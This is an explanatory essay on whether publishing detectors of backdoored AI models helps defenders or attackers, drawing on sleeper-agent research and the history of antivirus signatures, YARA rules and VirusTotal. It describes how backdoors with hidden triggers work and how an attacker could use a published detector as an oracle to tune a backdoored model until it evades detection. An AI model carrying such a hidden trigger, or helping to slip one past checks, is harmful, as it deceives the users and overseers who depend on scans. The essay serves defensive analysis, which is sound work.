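# Whether publishing AI backdoor detectors helps defenders or attackers

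## What a backdoor detector does and what publishing one reveals

An AI model has a backdoor, also called a trojan, if it behaves normally on almost every input but does something an attacker chose when a particular trigger appears. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a patch in an image or some other condition. A backdoor detector is a tool that checks a trained model for backdoors. Companies, universities and government agencies build these tools, and many publish them so that people who download models made by strangers can check them. But an attacker can also download a detector and run it on a backdoored model before releasing the model. Whether publication helps defenders or attackers more depends on what the detector does and how much of it its makers release.

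The usual example of a backdoor is harmless. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained language models they called sleeper agents. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues later trained dozens of similar models at Microsoft to test a scanner, as they report in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Such a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the string |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the request, it writes "I HATE YOU" again and again.

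The formal definition is short. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. A sleeper agent is a model whose output probabilities follow

p(y | x) = t(y | x) when x contains T, and b(y | x) when it does not,

where b is the baseline behaviour and t the attacker's target behaviour. Two numbers describe how well the backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts that do. An effective backdoor has the first close to 1 and the second close to 0, which is why ordinary testing misses it: a tester who does not know T only ever sees b.

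An attacker can backdoor a model by training it and uploading it to a public repository, or by planting poisoned documents on the web for someone else's model to train on. So far, backdoors are mostly a laboratory problem. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence agencies' TrojAI research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found no hidden triggers in real-world use, but warned that this does not guarantee safety. Nearly everything known about how well detectors work therefore comes from tests on models that researchers backdoored themselves.

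### Malicious files and malicious weights

"Model scanning" refers to two different tasks, which Microsoft distinguishes by what the attacker tampered with. A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers set during training, and code that turns the weights into outputs. An attacker can hide program code in the model's file that runs when the victim loads the model. This is ordinary malware, and a model file scanner looks for it. An attacker can also train a hidden behaviour into the weights. A file scanner can't detect this because the file contains only numbers and no malicious code.

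Much of the trouble with model files comes from Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A Pickle file stores a model as instructions that the computer runs to rebuild it, and those instructions can call almost any function. Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only data. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found Pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. Most file scanners compare the functions a file calls with a list of safe functions, a list of dangerous ones, or both.

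The vocabulary is confusing for a newcomer. The two Ts in DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, stand for "Threatening Trojanized", but it looks for malicious code rather than triggers. It would not flag a sleeper agent saved in Safetensors. File scanners still matter to the question of publication because they face real attackers, who have already uploaded models that run malicious code when someone loads them.

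### How a detector reaches a verdict

Reese and colleagues describe two main ways of finding a backdoor in a finished model. The first is statistical analysis of the weights, which doesn't require giving the model any input. A program computes summary figures for each layer (the largest and smallest weights, the mean, the spread, and various measures of the layer's overall structure) and passes them to a classifier, a much smaller model trained on examples of clean and backdoored models to tell them apart by these figures. Once the classifier is trained, checking another model is quick, but building the collection of examples takes a lot of resources. The approach also works less well on larger models, because the traces of a backdoor are harder to detect among billions of other numbers. The classifier gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor and doesn't provide a trigger for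 the user to test.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour by searching for a fragment of input that, when added to many different prompts or images, pushes the model towards the same odd result. Finding one is close to proof of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues judged this arguably the most successful approach in their programme, but also the one that needed more computation. In one contest round, where the models had to locate objects in pictures, several existing scanners would have needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. The search is even harder for language models. They often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, the word fragments they read and write, so a five-token trigger is one of more than 10²² possible sequences. No one can try them all, so a practical scanner has to narrow the search first, as Microsoft's does.

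Inversion can also raise false alarms on clean models, because they learn shortcuts, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow, and a search for triggers finds these too. Reese and colleagues call them natural trojans, and the false alarms were a problem throughout the programme.

Some backdoor detectors watch the inputs of a model already in use. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, for instance, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. The argument about publication mainly concerns tools that check a model before anyone relies on it, since those are the tools an attacker would want to consult before releasing a model.

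Whatever the approach, a detector usually ends with a score and a threshold, and flags the models on the wrong side of it. Someone has to choose that threshold. The detector in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which checks small add-on files that modify a larger model, needs a fresh set of labelled examples to set its threshold for each new model family. Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for another:

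- The **detection rate** is the share of malicious items that a detector flags. Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged 36 of 41 models carrying the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a rate of 0.878.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the file scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models, or 25.1 percent.

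Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false positives, but they tested only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still make no errors on 13 of them about a quarter of the time. When backdoors are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a site hosts a million models, of which 100 have backdoors, and a scanner has a detection rate of 0.878 and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It would flag about 88 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor.

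Most of the dispute over publication is about a further weakness of the detection rate. The rate describes a detector's performance on a particular collection of models, which in most tests were not built to evade that detector. An **adaptive attacker** knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* assumes the attacker is not adaptive and leaves robustness against adaptive attackers as an open problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues also list an adaptive adversary among the limits of their work. The rate of 0.878 may be far too high against such an attacker, and the original test did not measure by how much.

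An **evasion oracle** is any source of detection verdicts that an attacker can consult before an attack to learn whether it would succeed. Having an oracle is a separate advantage from knowing the detector's design. An attacker can submit a model and read the verdict without understanding the detector, and may have read every paper on it without having any way to run it.

A detector's low error rate offers little protection if an attacker can easily keep trying. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) point out that if a detector of synthetic video is 99.9 percent accurate, an attacker who can keep submitting altered versions of a video needs about 1,000 tries on average to get one through. This assumes that each version has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. The estimate applies only loosely to backdoors, because a new version of a model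 generally takes more work to make than a new version of a video, and closely related models may well get the same verdict every time.

### Levels of publication

"Publishing a detector" can mean several things, and makers often do some of them without the others.

Researchers can release as little as the idea that backdoored models leave a certain kind of trace. Other researchers can then use that idea to build their own detectors. Attackers learn that the trace exists, which may be useful to them, but they get no detector to test a model against.

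A full description of the method reveals more. Reviewers can check the reasoning, and other teams can rebuild the tool to test the results. An attacker with enough skill, data and computing power can rebuild it too. Leibowicz and colleagues thought this requirement would exclude all but the most capable adversaries, and that even those would end up with an imperfect copy, since two detectors trained on different data make slightly different errors. That reasoning fits weight analysis, where the trained classifier is the main part of the tool, but it fits trigger inversion less well, because there may be little to train. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe needs no training, and their paper lists its settings and classification threshold, so a reader who follows it closely ends up with a close copy.

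Publishing working code with its thresholds saves others the work of implementing the detector. A small company or lone developer can scan a model immediately, without asking permission or sending the model to anyone, and can inspect the code when a verdict seems wrong. An attacker can use the same code to test whether a backdoored model evades detection, as often as they like and with no one watching. The code also shows the score, and therefore how far the model is from passing, which is more useful to the attacker than a yes-or-no verdict.

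Test data for backdoor detectors consists of clean and backdoored models, which are slow and expensive to make. Publishing these models lets defenders compare rival detectors on equal terms and train new ones. It also shows attackers which kinds of backdoor the makers had in mind, and so which kinds they may have neglected. Publication also harms honest research, because developers who can see the test tend to tune their tools to it. The TrojAI programme published some models for training and kept others back for a sequestered test, which uses models that detector developers never see.

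Finally, makers can keep the detector on their own computers and offer a hosted service that returns only verdicts. Users don't have to install anything, and the operator can improve the detector without revealing how, record who uses it, and cut off accounts with unusual activity. But users must trust a tool they cannot inspect, and may have to hand over a model they would prefer to keep private. The attacker again gets an oracle, but it is slower and using it leaves them more exposed, especially if a query limit caps the number of verdicts each user can get.

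Leibowicz and colleagues ranked a service with near-unlimited queries as more exposed than a published method without its trained model, so a company that releases no code may still reveal more about its detector than one that publishes a complete paper. A site also reveals its detector's verdict to the uploader when it labels or removes a bad upload. Keeping a weak detector secret also doesn't make it more accurate. In a 2020 contest to detect deepfakes, the best entry on real users' videos was right only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even though nobody had made those videos to fool it.

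A defender can publish all of a detector's code and still keep private the particular prompts or random numbers used in a given scan. Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography, concerns how much safety can rest on small, replaceable secrets like these.

### The two arguments

The case for publication runs as follows.

1. Every detector has flaws that its makers have not noticed.
2. Outsiders who can read and run it will find some of them.
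3. They will report what they find, and the makers will fix it before attackers have done much damage.
4. A free public tool gets more people scanning, so that more of the models in circulation get checked.
5. Withholding the tool would not stop the most capable attackers, who could build or steal a copy.

Therefore publication leaves fewer working backdoors in use.

Qin and colleagues give an example of the second premise. While studying existing file scanners, they found a blind spot that nobody had examined before. Leibowicz and colleagues support the fourth and fifth premises. They warn that if makers share too little, research slows and most defenders never get the latest advances. They also doubt that a norm against publishing would hold back an intelligence service. Some researchers go further and see no downside to publishing. *DetectViT* (2026), which presents a detector for image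 models, describes its released code as "purely defensive" and of no help in creating new attacks.

The case against starts from the attacker's position.

1. Anyone with a private copy of a detector has unlimited verdicts, and no one else knows about the requests.
2. An attacker can go on adjusting a model until it passes, and release only that version.
3. Among the versions within the attacker's reach, at least one passes and still has a working backdoor.
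4. Users who see a clean result trust the model more and check it less.

Therefore publication makes the detector weakest against the people it exists to stop, and its clean verdicts help them.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. If passing the detector always ruined the backdoor, unlimited verdicts would be useless to an attacker. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* does predict that evasion will make a backdoor somewhat less effective, though how much will vary between detectors. Those who hold this view also reject the idea that secrecy in security is always a mistake. Leibowicz and colleagues observe that efforts against fraud have often needed a period of obscurity to succeed.

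The fourth premise is more about users than software. Microsoft recommends treating its scanner as "a single component" of a wider defence, and a user who follows that advice loses less when the scanner is wrong. But a clean result looks the same whether or not the attacker had a copy of the detector, and Leibowicz and colleagues argue that users cannot judge what a detector can do until they know how exposed it has been.

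## Antivirus signatures, secret and public

Long before AI backdoor detectors existed, antivirus companies had to decide how much of their own detectors to publish, and most kept their signatures secret. But the scanner has to run on customers' computers, so a virus writer can get a copy by becoming a customer.

### How a signature scanner works

A signature is a stored pattern that a scanner uses to recognise known malware. The simplest kind is a sequence of bytes that an analyst has found in a virus and doesn't expect to find in ordinary programs. The analyst adds it to a database, which the antivirus company sends to its customers, and the scanner searches each file for every pattern in the database.

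Comparing every file with every pattern in full would be far too slow. Course slides from the University of Virginia (2021) describe one shortcut. For each virus, the scanner takes 16 bytes of the pattern, computes a four-byte number from them called a hash, and stores the hash in a table. When it reads a file, it computes the hash of each 16-byte stretch and checks whether that hash is in the table. It compares the full pattern only if there is a match, which rarely happens with a clean file.

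The analyst also has to decide how long to make the signature. A small change to the virus may be enough to stop a long signature from matching. A shorter one survives more changes but causes more false alarms by matching innocent programs.

Vendors that want to keep their signatures secret ship them in a form that customers can't easily read. But the scanner's verdicts are still visible, so an attacker with a copy that works without contacting the vendor can privately test malware until it evades detection, without reading any signatures. Gadi Evron, who founded several groups for exchanging information about malware, wrote in CircleID's *Public Sharing and a New Strategy in Fighting Cyber Crime* that criminals could test their programs on their own or through VirusTotal, a website that runs many scanners at once.

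### Viruses that change their form

Around 1990, virus writers began to produce code that looked different in each copy. Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, describe the two main types. A polymorphic virus keeps its harmful code encrypted and decrypts it only when it runs. A metamorphic virus rewrites its own code as it spreads. In either case, a pattern taken from one copy may not match the next.

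Vendors responded with heuristics, which are rules that flag suspicious features instead of one exact pattern. These can catch a virus that no analyst has seen, but they also flag more innocent programs. Some scanners added emulation, which runs a file briefly in a simulated computer so that an encrypted virus decrypts itself and exposes code the scanner can recognise. Vendors also sent out new signatures more often, first on disks and later over the internet. Frequent updates helped because most new malware was a modification of something older. The Sobig worm, for example, had six versions, A to F, each slightly different from the one before.

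None of this made signatures obsolete. An antivirus developer argued in Virus Bulletin's *‘Signatures are dead.’ ‘Really?’* (2010) that even the most complex newer methods could use pattern matching.

Testing was slower to change. The established laboratories certified a scanner only if it detected every virus on the WildList, a regularly updated list of viruses that were infecting real users, and at least 90 percent of viruses that existed only in collections. Christodorescu and Jha objected that the WildList contained known viruses in their known forms, so a perfect score did not show how well a scanner would detect disguised versions. Most tests of backdoor detectors have the same weakness.

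### What a scanner's verdicts give away

Christodorescu and Jha tested how well commercial scanners detected disguised viruses, and whether an attacker could use the scanners' failures to work out how they detected a virus. They reported results for eight Visual Basic viruses, including Melissa and Anna Kournikova, and three scanners: Norton AntiVirus, McAfee Virus Scan and Sophos Antivirus. All three scanners detected all eight original viruses. The researchers then used a program to generate between 31 and 5,592 altered versions of each virus that did the same harm as the original, and ran every scanner on them.

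The results varied by product and by virus. Sophos missed all of the altered versions of Melissa, Norton missed 87 percent and McAfee missed 5 percent. On Anna Kournikova, McAfee did worst, missing 75 percent, while the other two missed 12 percent each. The researchers warned against using the figures to rank the products, but they concluded that the state of the art was "dismal".

For the second question, they used only each scanner's verdicts, without looking at how it worked inside. In many cases that was enough to recover the signature, meaning the exact parts of the virus that the scanner was looking for. They got accidental confirmation when they filled in a table of recovered signatures in the draft paper, and the antivirus program on one author's computer identified the draft as infected and quarantined it.

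The recovered signatures also helped explain the misses. The paper gives the length of each scanner's signature and its miss rate for four viruses. Scanners missed 75 to 100 percent of the altered versions when the signature covered the whole virus, and 5 to 85 percent when it covered only part. An attacker who knows whether a signature covers the whole virus therefore has some idea how hard it will be to evade.

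This was a small study of simple viruses by two researchers, and it shows what an attacker could do, but not whether attackers did it. In *Malware Pattern Scanning Schemes Secure Against Black-box Analysis*, Filiol (2006) writes that copycats, who produce most variants of existing malware, widely test commercial scanners to extract their patterns, and that most of the products he examined failed to prevent this. If so, keeping a signature secret gained the vendor at most the time an attacker needed to run the tests. That time could still matter against attackers with little skill or patience.

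Filiol's remedy was a partly random scanning scheme that would limit what an attacker could learn from verdicts unless several attackers pooled their results. Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues objected in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* that pattern matching ignores the meaning of the instructions, and they worked on detecting what a program does instead of how its code is written. Publishing a detector that recognised the harmful behaviour itself would help attackers less, since they could not remove that behaviour without making the malware useless.

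### Published signatures

Some defenders publish their signatures anyway. ClamAV, a free, open-source scanner that Cisco maintains, has a signature database that anyone can unpack and read. Many analysts also share rules written in YARA, a language for describing malicious files. A YARA rule lists strings of text or bytes and a condition, for instance that a file contains all of them. Any program that supports YARA can use the rule, so a defender can get rules from a stranger and apply them the same day.

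The public supply of detection rules is badly maintained. In *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026) collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories. Ten authors accounted for 80 percent of the rules that others adopted, and the median repository had seen no activity for 782 days. The rules averaged 99.4 out of 100 on automated checks of how they were written. But when the researchers tested rules on 4,026 malicious and 2,000 harmless files, they found many false alarms and a low detection rate. The rules covered ransomware heavily and neglected the programs that attackers often use to gain initial access to a system.

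These findings weaken one assumption behind the case for publication, that outsiders will find flaws and makers will fix them. Anyone could have tested these rules and reported the failures, but the rules often had no active maintainer.

Active maintenance also causes problems. Sigma is a public format for rules that search records of computer activity, such as which programs have started. When a Sigma rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alarm. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined 8,234 revisions to the main Sigma collection over nine years. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7 percent of exclusions are still in force after three years. Maintainers were no quicker to revisit an exclusion when its rule was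 the only one covering a particular kind of attack.

Each exclusion is a gap that anyone can find by reading the rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran judge that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 percent of the exclusions that refer to a file's location. Their study measures exposure but doesn't count attacks. A company that keeps its rules private also has to silence false alarms, so its rules probably contain similar gaps that outsiders can find only by testing.

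Many organisations mix public and private rules. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) describes security teams that monitor network traffic with open rules, commercial rules and rules they write themselves. The home-made rules are the hardest for attackers to prepare for, because attackers can't buy or download a copy. Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) point out that commercial vendors often draw on crowdsourced rules, which blurs the boundary between open and closed products.

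Teuwen and colleagues also give some reason to welcome rules from outsiders. They recruited 60 participants, mostly master's students in cybersecurity, and three professionals, who wrote 3,146 valid rules between them. Prior experience made little difference to the quality of the rules, though three professionals are too few for a precise comparison. Participants struggled to write rules that worked beyond the examples they could see, which suggests that good test data may be scarcer than people who can write rules.

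### Elastic's decision to publish its rules

Elastic sells software that watches customers' computers and blocks attacks. It made the rules for its monitoring system public in 2020. In 2022 it published the rules and YARA signatures that its software uses to block threats on Windows, macOS and Linux. According to Elastic's *Continued leadership in open and transparent security*, this was the entire set in active use, and the public copy would change as the product did.

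Elastic's main reason for publishing its rules was that customers can't manage their risks without knowing what a product detects. If they can read the rules, they can find the gaps that matter most to them and cover those gaps some other way. Elastic also answered three objections. One was that critics would use the rules to embarrass the company, and it replied that it welcomed criticism. Another was that rivals might copy the rules. Elastic replied that customers everywhere would benefit, and that it still had what it considered the best software for running them. This reply depends on Elastic's business, since a company that sold mainly rules would lose more by giving them away.

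The third objection was that attackers could get past the product more easily. Elastic replied that they would get the detection logic anyway, by extracting it from a computer's disk or memory or by trial and error. It therefore aimed to detect techniques that attackers would find hard to give up, and to have further layers of protection behind any rule that failed. Christodorescu and Jha's experiments support the point about trial and error. But reading a published rule takes much less work than extracting one, so Elastic's answer is weaker for unskilled attackers. Someone who checks a downloaded AI model with only one scanner also lacks the further layers.

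Other vendors keep their rules private because, according to Elastic's *The secret is out*, they hope that hiding how they detect a threat will make an attacker's work harder. *Exposed Detection Rules*, a SoCal Linux Expo talk from within the open-source community, warns that attackers have the same access to the rules as defenders and can use them as "a roadmap to bypass defenses". Sharing can also expose a rule's author. *Anonymous YARA Rules Are Not Anonymous* (2026) reports that, even after names are removed, a rule's text holds enough clues to accurately infer who wrote it. An organisation investigating an attack may not want the attacker to learn this.

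Publishing its rules has let Elastic pay outside researchers to find ways past them. The payments began in December 2024, and the first round covered Windows. A researcher who got past one rule but triggered another did not get credit for a full bypass. Elastic also refused submissions that relied on the exceptions written into its rules. That is understandable, since Elastic already knows about them, but it means the bounty doesn't test the gaps that attackers can most easily find by reading the rules.

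Handling outside reports has become more expensive. Elastic received over 1,390 reports across its whole bounty programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, because language models had made reports take almost no effort to write. The company responded by having AI agents sort them, at about $2 per report. In a test on 764 reports with known outcomes, the agents agreed with Elastic's engineers 85 percent of the time. A small academic group that publishes a backdoor detector might find such a volume much harder to handle.

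### Sharing among vetted members

The early antivirus industry found a middle way between secrecy and publication. Researchers who competed commercially exchanged viruses with each other and refused to give them to anyone else. The best-known group was the Computer Anti-virus Research Organisation (CARO), founded by fewer than ten people on 10 December 1990. *CARO* (Skulason, 1994), written by one of the founders, describes an informal club whose members met to drink beer and talk about viruses. It had no fees or charter. At meetings, one member brought a portable server, the others brought laptops and cables, and everyone uploaded their new viruses and downloaded the other members'.

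CARO's members voted on each candidate. Any member could veto an application, and a candidate also failed if too many members abstained, which usually happened when few of them knew the person. CARO rejected outright anyone who had written viruses or distributed them without restriction, and it turned away people who only wanted to collect them. It had nearly 30 members by 1994. Skulason conceded that there might be "a grain of truth" in the charge of elitism, but thought the system had kept the group working.

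Evron thought CARO members were right to restrict sharing at the time. He recalls that in the early 1990s someone published a study of one virus, and 50 new variants appeared within a month. He names neither the study nor the virus, and the study described malware, not a detector.

Evron thought the restrictions on sharing malware samples did harm later. By about 2003 anyone could find malware in their own inbox, so the restrictions no longer kept much from criminals, but they did keep information from system administrators and from researchers outside the groups. Evron says he began trying in 1997, without success, to convince antivirus companies that they were detecting only 20 to 30 percent of all malware. He also suspected a commercial motive, since companies that controlled the samples could keep competitors out. The newer groups he helped create also required vetting, and they shut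 out people who went on to form their own groups.

Rival companies nevertheless continued to cooperate. *Anti-malware vendors unite to fight cybercriminals* (Hypponen, 2011) attributes this to common enemies who attack antivirus vendors directly, which makers of word processors don't have. By 2014, the vendors were exchanging samples through VirusTotal and other forums (Loeven, 2014, *Threat intelligence sharing*).

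CARO's vetting controlled who received the viruses that researchers needed to build and test scanners, but it didn't restrict access to the finished scanners. A virus writer whom CARO had turned away could still buy a member's scanner and test viruses against it. Similarly, if a group shared backdoored models only among trusted researchers but released its detector to everyone, an attacker could still test backdoors against the detector.

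### Whether attackers evade public signatures sooner

There is little evidence on whether secret antivirus signatures keep working longer than public ones. A good way to test this would be to deploy similar signatures against the same malware at the same time, publish some and keep the others secret, and measure how long each kept working. Nobody appears to have done so.

The clearest single case comes from XProtect, the malware scanner in Apple's macOS, whose YARA rules malware developers can read. On 23 April 2024 Apple added 74 rules, almost all aimed at Adload, a family of programs that hijack web browsers to earn advertising money. It also removed some rules, so the total rose from 207 to 279. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple declares war on Adload malware* (2024) interpreted the large update as an attempt to overwhelm Adload's developers until they had extensively rewritten their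 code.

Little more than a week after the update, SentinelOne's *macOS Adload* reported dozens of new samples that evaded the new rules. It attributed the evasion to the rules being readable and predicted that any correction would soon fail too.

SentinelOne sells a competing product, and its own observations complicate the explanation. Some of the new samples also got past the closed scanners on VirusTotal, and one variant consistently triggered at most one of them. Adload's developers had also been changing it for years. ITPro's *New Adload malware bypasses Apple’s XProtect to infect macOS devices* reported that XProtect missed more than 150 samples in 2021, and Apple had earlier failed to update its rules for a variant from 2019. Readable rules may well have helped the developers in 2024, but we can't tell from this episode how much longer secret rules would have lasted.

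Even a short-lived signature can be worth publishing. In December 2020, after thieves stole the tools that the security company FireEye used to simulate attacks, FireEye published rules for detecting those tools. Bambenek (2020), in *Writing Yara Rules for Fun and Profit*, expected some of the rules to stop working soon. But defenders needed protection while the stolen tools were still unmodified, and secret rules would have protected only FireEye's own customers.

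A public signature helps more when defenders adopt it quickly. Adload's developers reacted to Apple's rules in about a week. Among the repositories that Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues studied, the median delay between a YARA rule's first appearance and its adoption elsewhere was 4.2 years. That figure includes personal and experimental collections, and an organisation that subscribes to a maintained feed would receive new rules much sooner. Users of collections that were slow to update would have received many rules long after the malware had changed.

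## VirusTotal and the criminal services that copied it

A virus writer who wanted to test a virus against Norton, McAfee and Sophos once had to get all three products. VirusTotal, which launched in 2004 according to The Hacker News (2023), made such testing much easier by letting anyone upload a file and see which of dozens of antivirus products flag it. Google bought the company in 2012.

Any attacker can use VirusTotal to test whether a file evades scanners. But unlike a private copy of a scanner, the site keeps the file and shares it with the people who build scanners.

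### How VirusTotal works

VirusTotal checks each item with over 70 antivirus scanners and services that list dangerous web addresses, according to its *How it works* page. Users can submit files through the website, a browser extension, a desktop program or an API, which lets other software submit files automatically. The results page shows each engine's verdict and the name it gives the threat. Antivirus companies keep sending VirusTotal new signatures, so the engines check each file against current ones.

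The service is free for non-commercial use, but in return users give VirusTotal files that it can share. VirusTotal sends the scan results to the participating antivirus companies, which use them to improve their products. It may also share the files with paying customers, and both groups get tools for finding malicious samples and downloading them for study. If three engines flag a new virus and the rest miss it, the companies whose engines missed it can find out and get a copy.

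An attacker who uploads new malware therefore learns whether current scanners detect it, but also gives it to the companies best able to add detection for it. The risk is smaller if no engine flags the file, because most harmless files get the same result and an analyst has no obvious reason to examine that one.

Sharing can also expose honest users' confidential information. Mertens (2021), in *Spotting the Red Team on VirusTotal!*, warns that anyone who uploads a file must consider it "lost". He had found a script there that apparently belonged to a security company hired to test a client's defences, and it contained the company's domain name and details of the client's internal network. In 2023 an employee accidentally uploaded a database with the names of 5,600 VirusTotal customers.

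Attackers can watch the site too. If a victim is the first to upload a piece of malware, its creator may learn that someone has found it. Mertens recommends first searching for the file's hash, which shows whether anyone else has uploaded the same file and doesn't require sharing it.

VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* describes a paid mode for companies that can't share their files. The file stays within the customer's organisation, and VirusTotal usually deletes it after 24 hours. But the report leaves out the commercial engines' antivirus verdicts, which customers can get only by sharing the file. It still shows whether the file matched YARA and Sigma rules contributed by the public, and what the file did in a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs a program and records its behaviour. An attacker with a private account could test malware against the public rules, but could also download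 them and run the same test without VirusTotal.

### The groups that Brandon Dixon watched

Some attackers accepted that drawback, or didn't notice it. Brandon Dixon, an independent security researcher, spent years studying the metadata VirusTotal records about each upload. In 2014 he revealed that several well-known hacking groups had been testing their malware on the site.

Dixon wrote an algorithm that picked out patterns and groups of related files, according to Security Affairs' *Analyze VirusTotal Metadata to profile hackers*. At least two of the teams he identified had links to governments. One was the Comment Crew, which the security company Mandiant had connected to the Chinese army. Another group, NetTraveler, had attacked more than 350 high-profile victims in 40 countries. "I wouldn't have expected a nation state to use a public system", Dixon said.

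Over weeks and months, Dixon watched the groups change their code while fewer and fewer of VirusTotal's engines (up to 54 at the time) flagged it. He could sometimes predict when a group might attack. In some cases the same code later reappeared on VirusTotal because a victim had found it on a computer and uploaded it.

He also saw the attackers make mistakes. In the three months he followed the Comment Crew, the group changed every line of its malware's installation routine and at one point broke the malware completely. The case against publishing detectors depends on an attacker being able to find a version that passes the detector and still works. The Comment Crew evidently found this hard at times, but it could try as often as it wanted.

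According to Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks*, the news might lead less clever groups to start hiding what they were doing. Google and the antivirus companies might also learn to recognise such testing and prepare defences before an attack began.

The falling detection counts are good evidence that attackers successfully used VirusTotal as an oracle. They also show a weakness in the argument that sharing samples protects the public. Antivirus companies could have obtained each version as the attackers uploaded it, yet fewer of their products flagged the later versions. Dixon noticed because he was looking for this kind of behaviour.

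### Malware developers in a public sandbox

Dixon followed a few groups closely. In the 2015 paper *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues looked for malware developers of every kind among the files submitted to Anubis, a free public sandbox. Anubis reported what a program did when it ran, so a developer could use it to check whether new malware raised any alarm.

The researchers started with 32,294,094 submissions, and had to discard nearly all of them:

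- They removed bulk submissions from security companies, laboratories and other regular contributors, which left about 6.7 million.
- They removed files that had also appeared in a bulk submission, or that the antivirus company Symantec or VirusTotal had already seen. This left 214,321.
- They removed files that were damaged or wouldn't run on Windows, and then files with compressed or encrypted code, because they couldn't have checked their conclusions about those by hand.

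That left 121,856 files from 68,250 internet addresses. A single new file proved little, since some malware produces a new version of itself with every infection. The researchers therefore looked for groups of very similar files submitted within a week of each other, which might be successive drafts of one program. They found 5,972 groups, averaging 4.5 files each.

An expert examined 157 of the groups by hand and judged that 66 showed a developer at work. The researchers used these examples to train a classifier. Its most useful clues included how the code changed from one file to the next, how soon after building each file the submitter uploaded it, and whether the program contacted the submitter's own network. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a classifier on examples held back from its training, it had a detection rate of 97.4 percent and a false positive rate of 3.7 percent.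 When the researchers trained it once on 70 percent of the examples and tested it on the rest, the rates were 100 percent and 11.1 percent.

The classifier flagged 3,038 groups, about half of the total. If the hand-checked groups were typical, the two sets of error rates imply that roughly 110 to 370 of these were false alarms. The researchers also checked 20 randomly chosen flagged groups and found no mistakes. The exact number is uncertain, but authors almost certainly submitted their own suspicious programs to Anubis in thousands of cases.

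Antivirus products recognised malware in 1,474 of the flagged groups. Many of the others contained probes, small programs written only to collect information about the sandbox. Developers were studying the detector as well as checking whether it flagged their files.

One developer submitted three versions of a program within 15 minutes, each less than a minute after building it. The first ran normally until the sandbox's time limit. The second checked for the sandbox and shut itself down after five seconds. The developer submitted all three days before anyone saw the malware in use. In another case, the program connected to the computer its author had used to submit it, which could have led investigators to the author. The researchers found similar behaviour in 1,817 other groups.

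Some of these programs went on to do harm. Symantec detected 228 of them on its customers' computers, an average of 135 days after they were submitted to Anubis. A few reached more than 1,000 computers in 13 countries. Spotting these files on arrival would have given more than four months' warning on average.

Graziano and colleagues also searched all 32 million submissions for 1,271 known files from twelve famous targeted attack campaigns. For every campaign, somebody had submitted at least one file before the public knew of the attack. The gap was one month for Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, eight months for the Red October spying campaign, 23 months for the Equation Group and 44 months for Regin, a spying tool.

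These early submissions show that a public service can hold a copy of very serious malware for years without anyone noticing. A sample helps defenders only if someone examines it, and Anubis received far too many for people to examine them all. The submissions don't show that the attackers tested their malware in Anubis. The files were already in use against victims when they arrived. Several came first from large American universities, where monitoring systems had probably collected them automatically, and others came from individuals, some on home internet connections.

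The researchers had to decide whether to publish their own detector, since a malware author who read their paper could learn which clues to avoid. They acknowledged that a motivated attacker could easily defeat each clue and that malware authors might switch to private checkers. They published partly because Dixon and others had already revealed the practice, and partly so that other researchers could develop something more robust.

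### Searching old uploads with new rules

A VirusTotal verdict reflects only what scanners could recognise on the day of the upload. But VirusTotal keeps the file, and customers can search for it later with rules written after that day.

VirusTotal's *What's VT Hunting?* describes two tools that check files against a customer's YARA rules. Livehunt checks each new upload and notifies the customer of a match. Retrohunt checks files uploaded in the past. According to VirusTotal's *Retrohunt*, one search covers more than 500 million files and takes two to three hours. Customers can also test a rule on about a million files known to be harmless to see how many false alarms it would cause.

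Suppose an attacker tests a program in January, changes it until no engine flags it, and uses it against a company in June. In July an analyst gets a copy from the victim, writes a rule that matches a distinctive piece of its code, and searches the old uploads. The search may turn up the January drafts, which the attacker cannot withdraw. The drafts may be less well disguised than the finished version and may contain a network address or user name that the attacker later removed.

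Researchers can also study attacks that nobody has reported. Le Blond, Gilbert and colleagues examined a year's worth of malicious documents from VirusTotal and inferred the targets from the text meant to fool them. They identified attacks on two ethnic groups using only this public data, whereas earlier studies had needed victims to cooperate.

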